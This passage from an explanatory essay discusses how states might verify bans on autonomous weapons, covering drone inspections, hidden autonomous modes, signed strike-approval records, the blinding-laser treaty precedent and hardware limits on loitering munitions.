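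Inspectors could also test a drone by cutting its link, placing a dummy lorry in front of it and waiting. If it attacks without a pilot's mark, they have proved that it can select its own targets. If it does nothing, the test proves very little, because an autonomous mode could stay hidden until the drone receives a code or reaches a certain place. Nobody meant to hide Knight Capital's old trading program, but it sat unused on a server for nine years until an order with the right marker started it.

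The software that selects targets may not be on the drone. A server at headquarters could choose a hundred vehicles and send each drone the position of one of them. To an inspector, every drone would appear to be following an order from its operators. CSIS argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system.

Investigators could learn more from records of attacks than from inspecting the weapon. Each operator could approve attacks with a personal key, similar to the keys that protect commands against forgery, and the control station could store each approval with the time and the image on the screen. Investigators could then establish that somebody had approved a strike. They might also find that the same person had approved 200 strikes in ten minutes, or one every three seconds, which is probably too fast to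 judge each one properly. A country's own courts and auditors could use such records, but an enemy government is unlikely to receive them during a war or to believe them.

A rule can be worth adopting even if nobody can inspect compliance in advance. The ban on attacking civilians can't be inspected in advance either, and states adopted the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers without any inspections. Such rules still affect what governments buy and what soldiers learn, and they give courts a standard to apply afterwards. But no military depended on blinding lasers, whereas an autonomous mode can determine whether a drone reaches its target despite jamming. A government losing a war would therefore be much more tempted to switch it on, and a government that expects its rival to do so has a reason not to sign.

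States could avoid part of the problem by regulating hardware. They could limit the flight time of munitions that search for targets without a link to an operator, or allow such munitions to carry only sensors that can't detect people. Inspectors could check both rules by examining a munition's fuel capacity and sensors. Cameras would be hard to restrict because piloted drones need them as much as autonomous drones do, and no army in Ukraine could give up its piloted drones.
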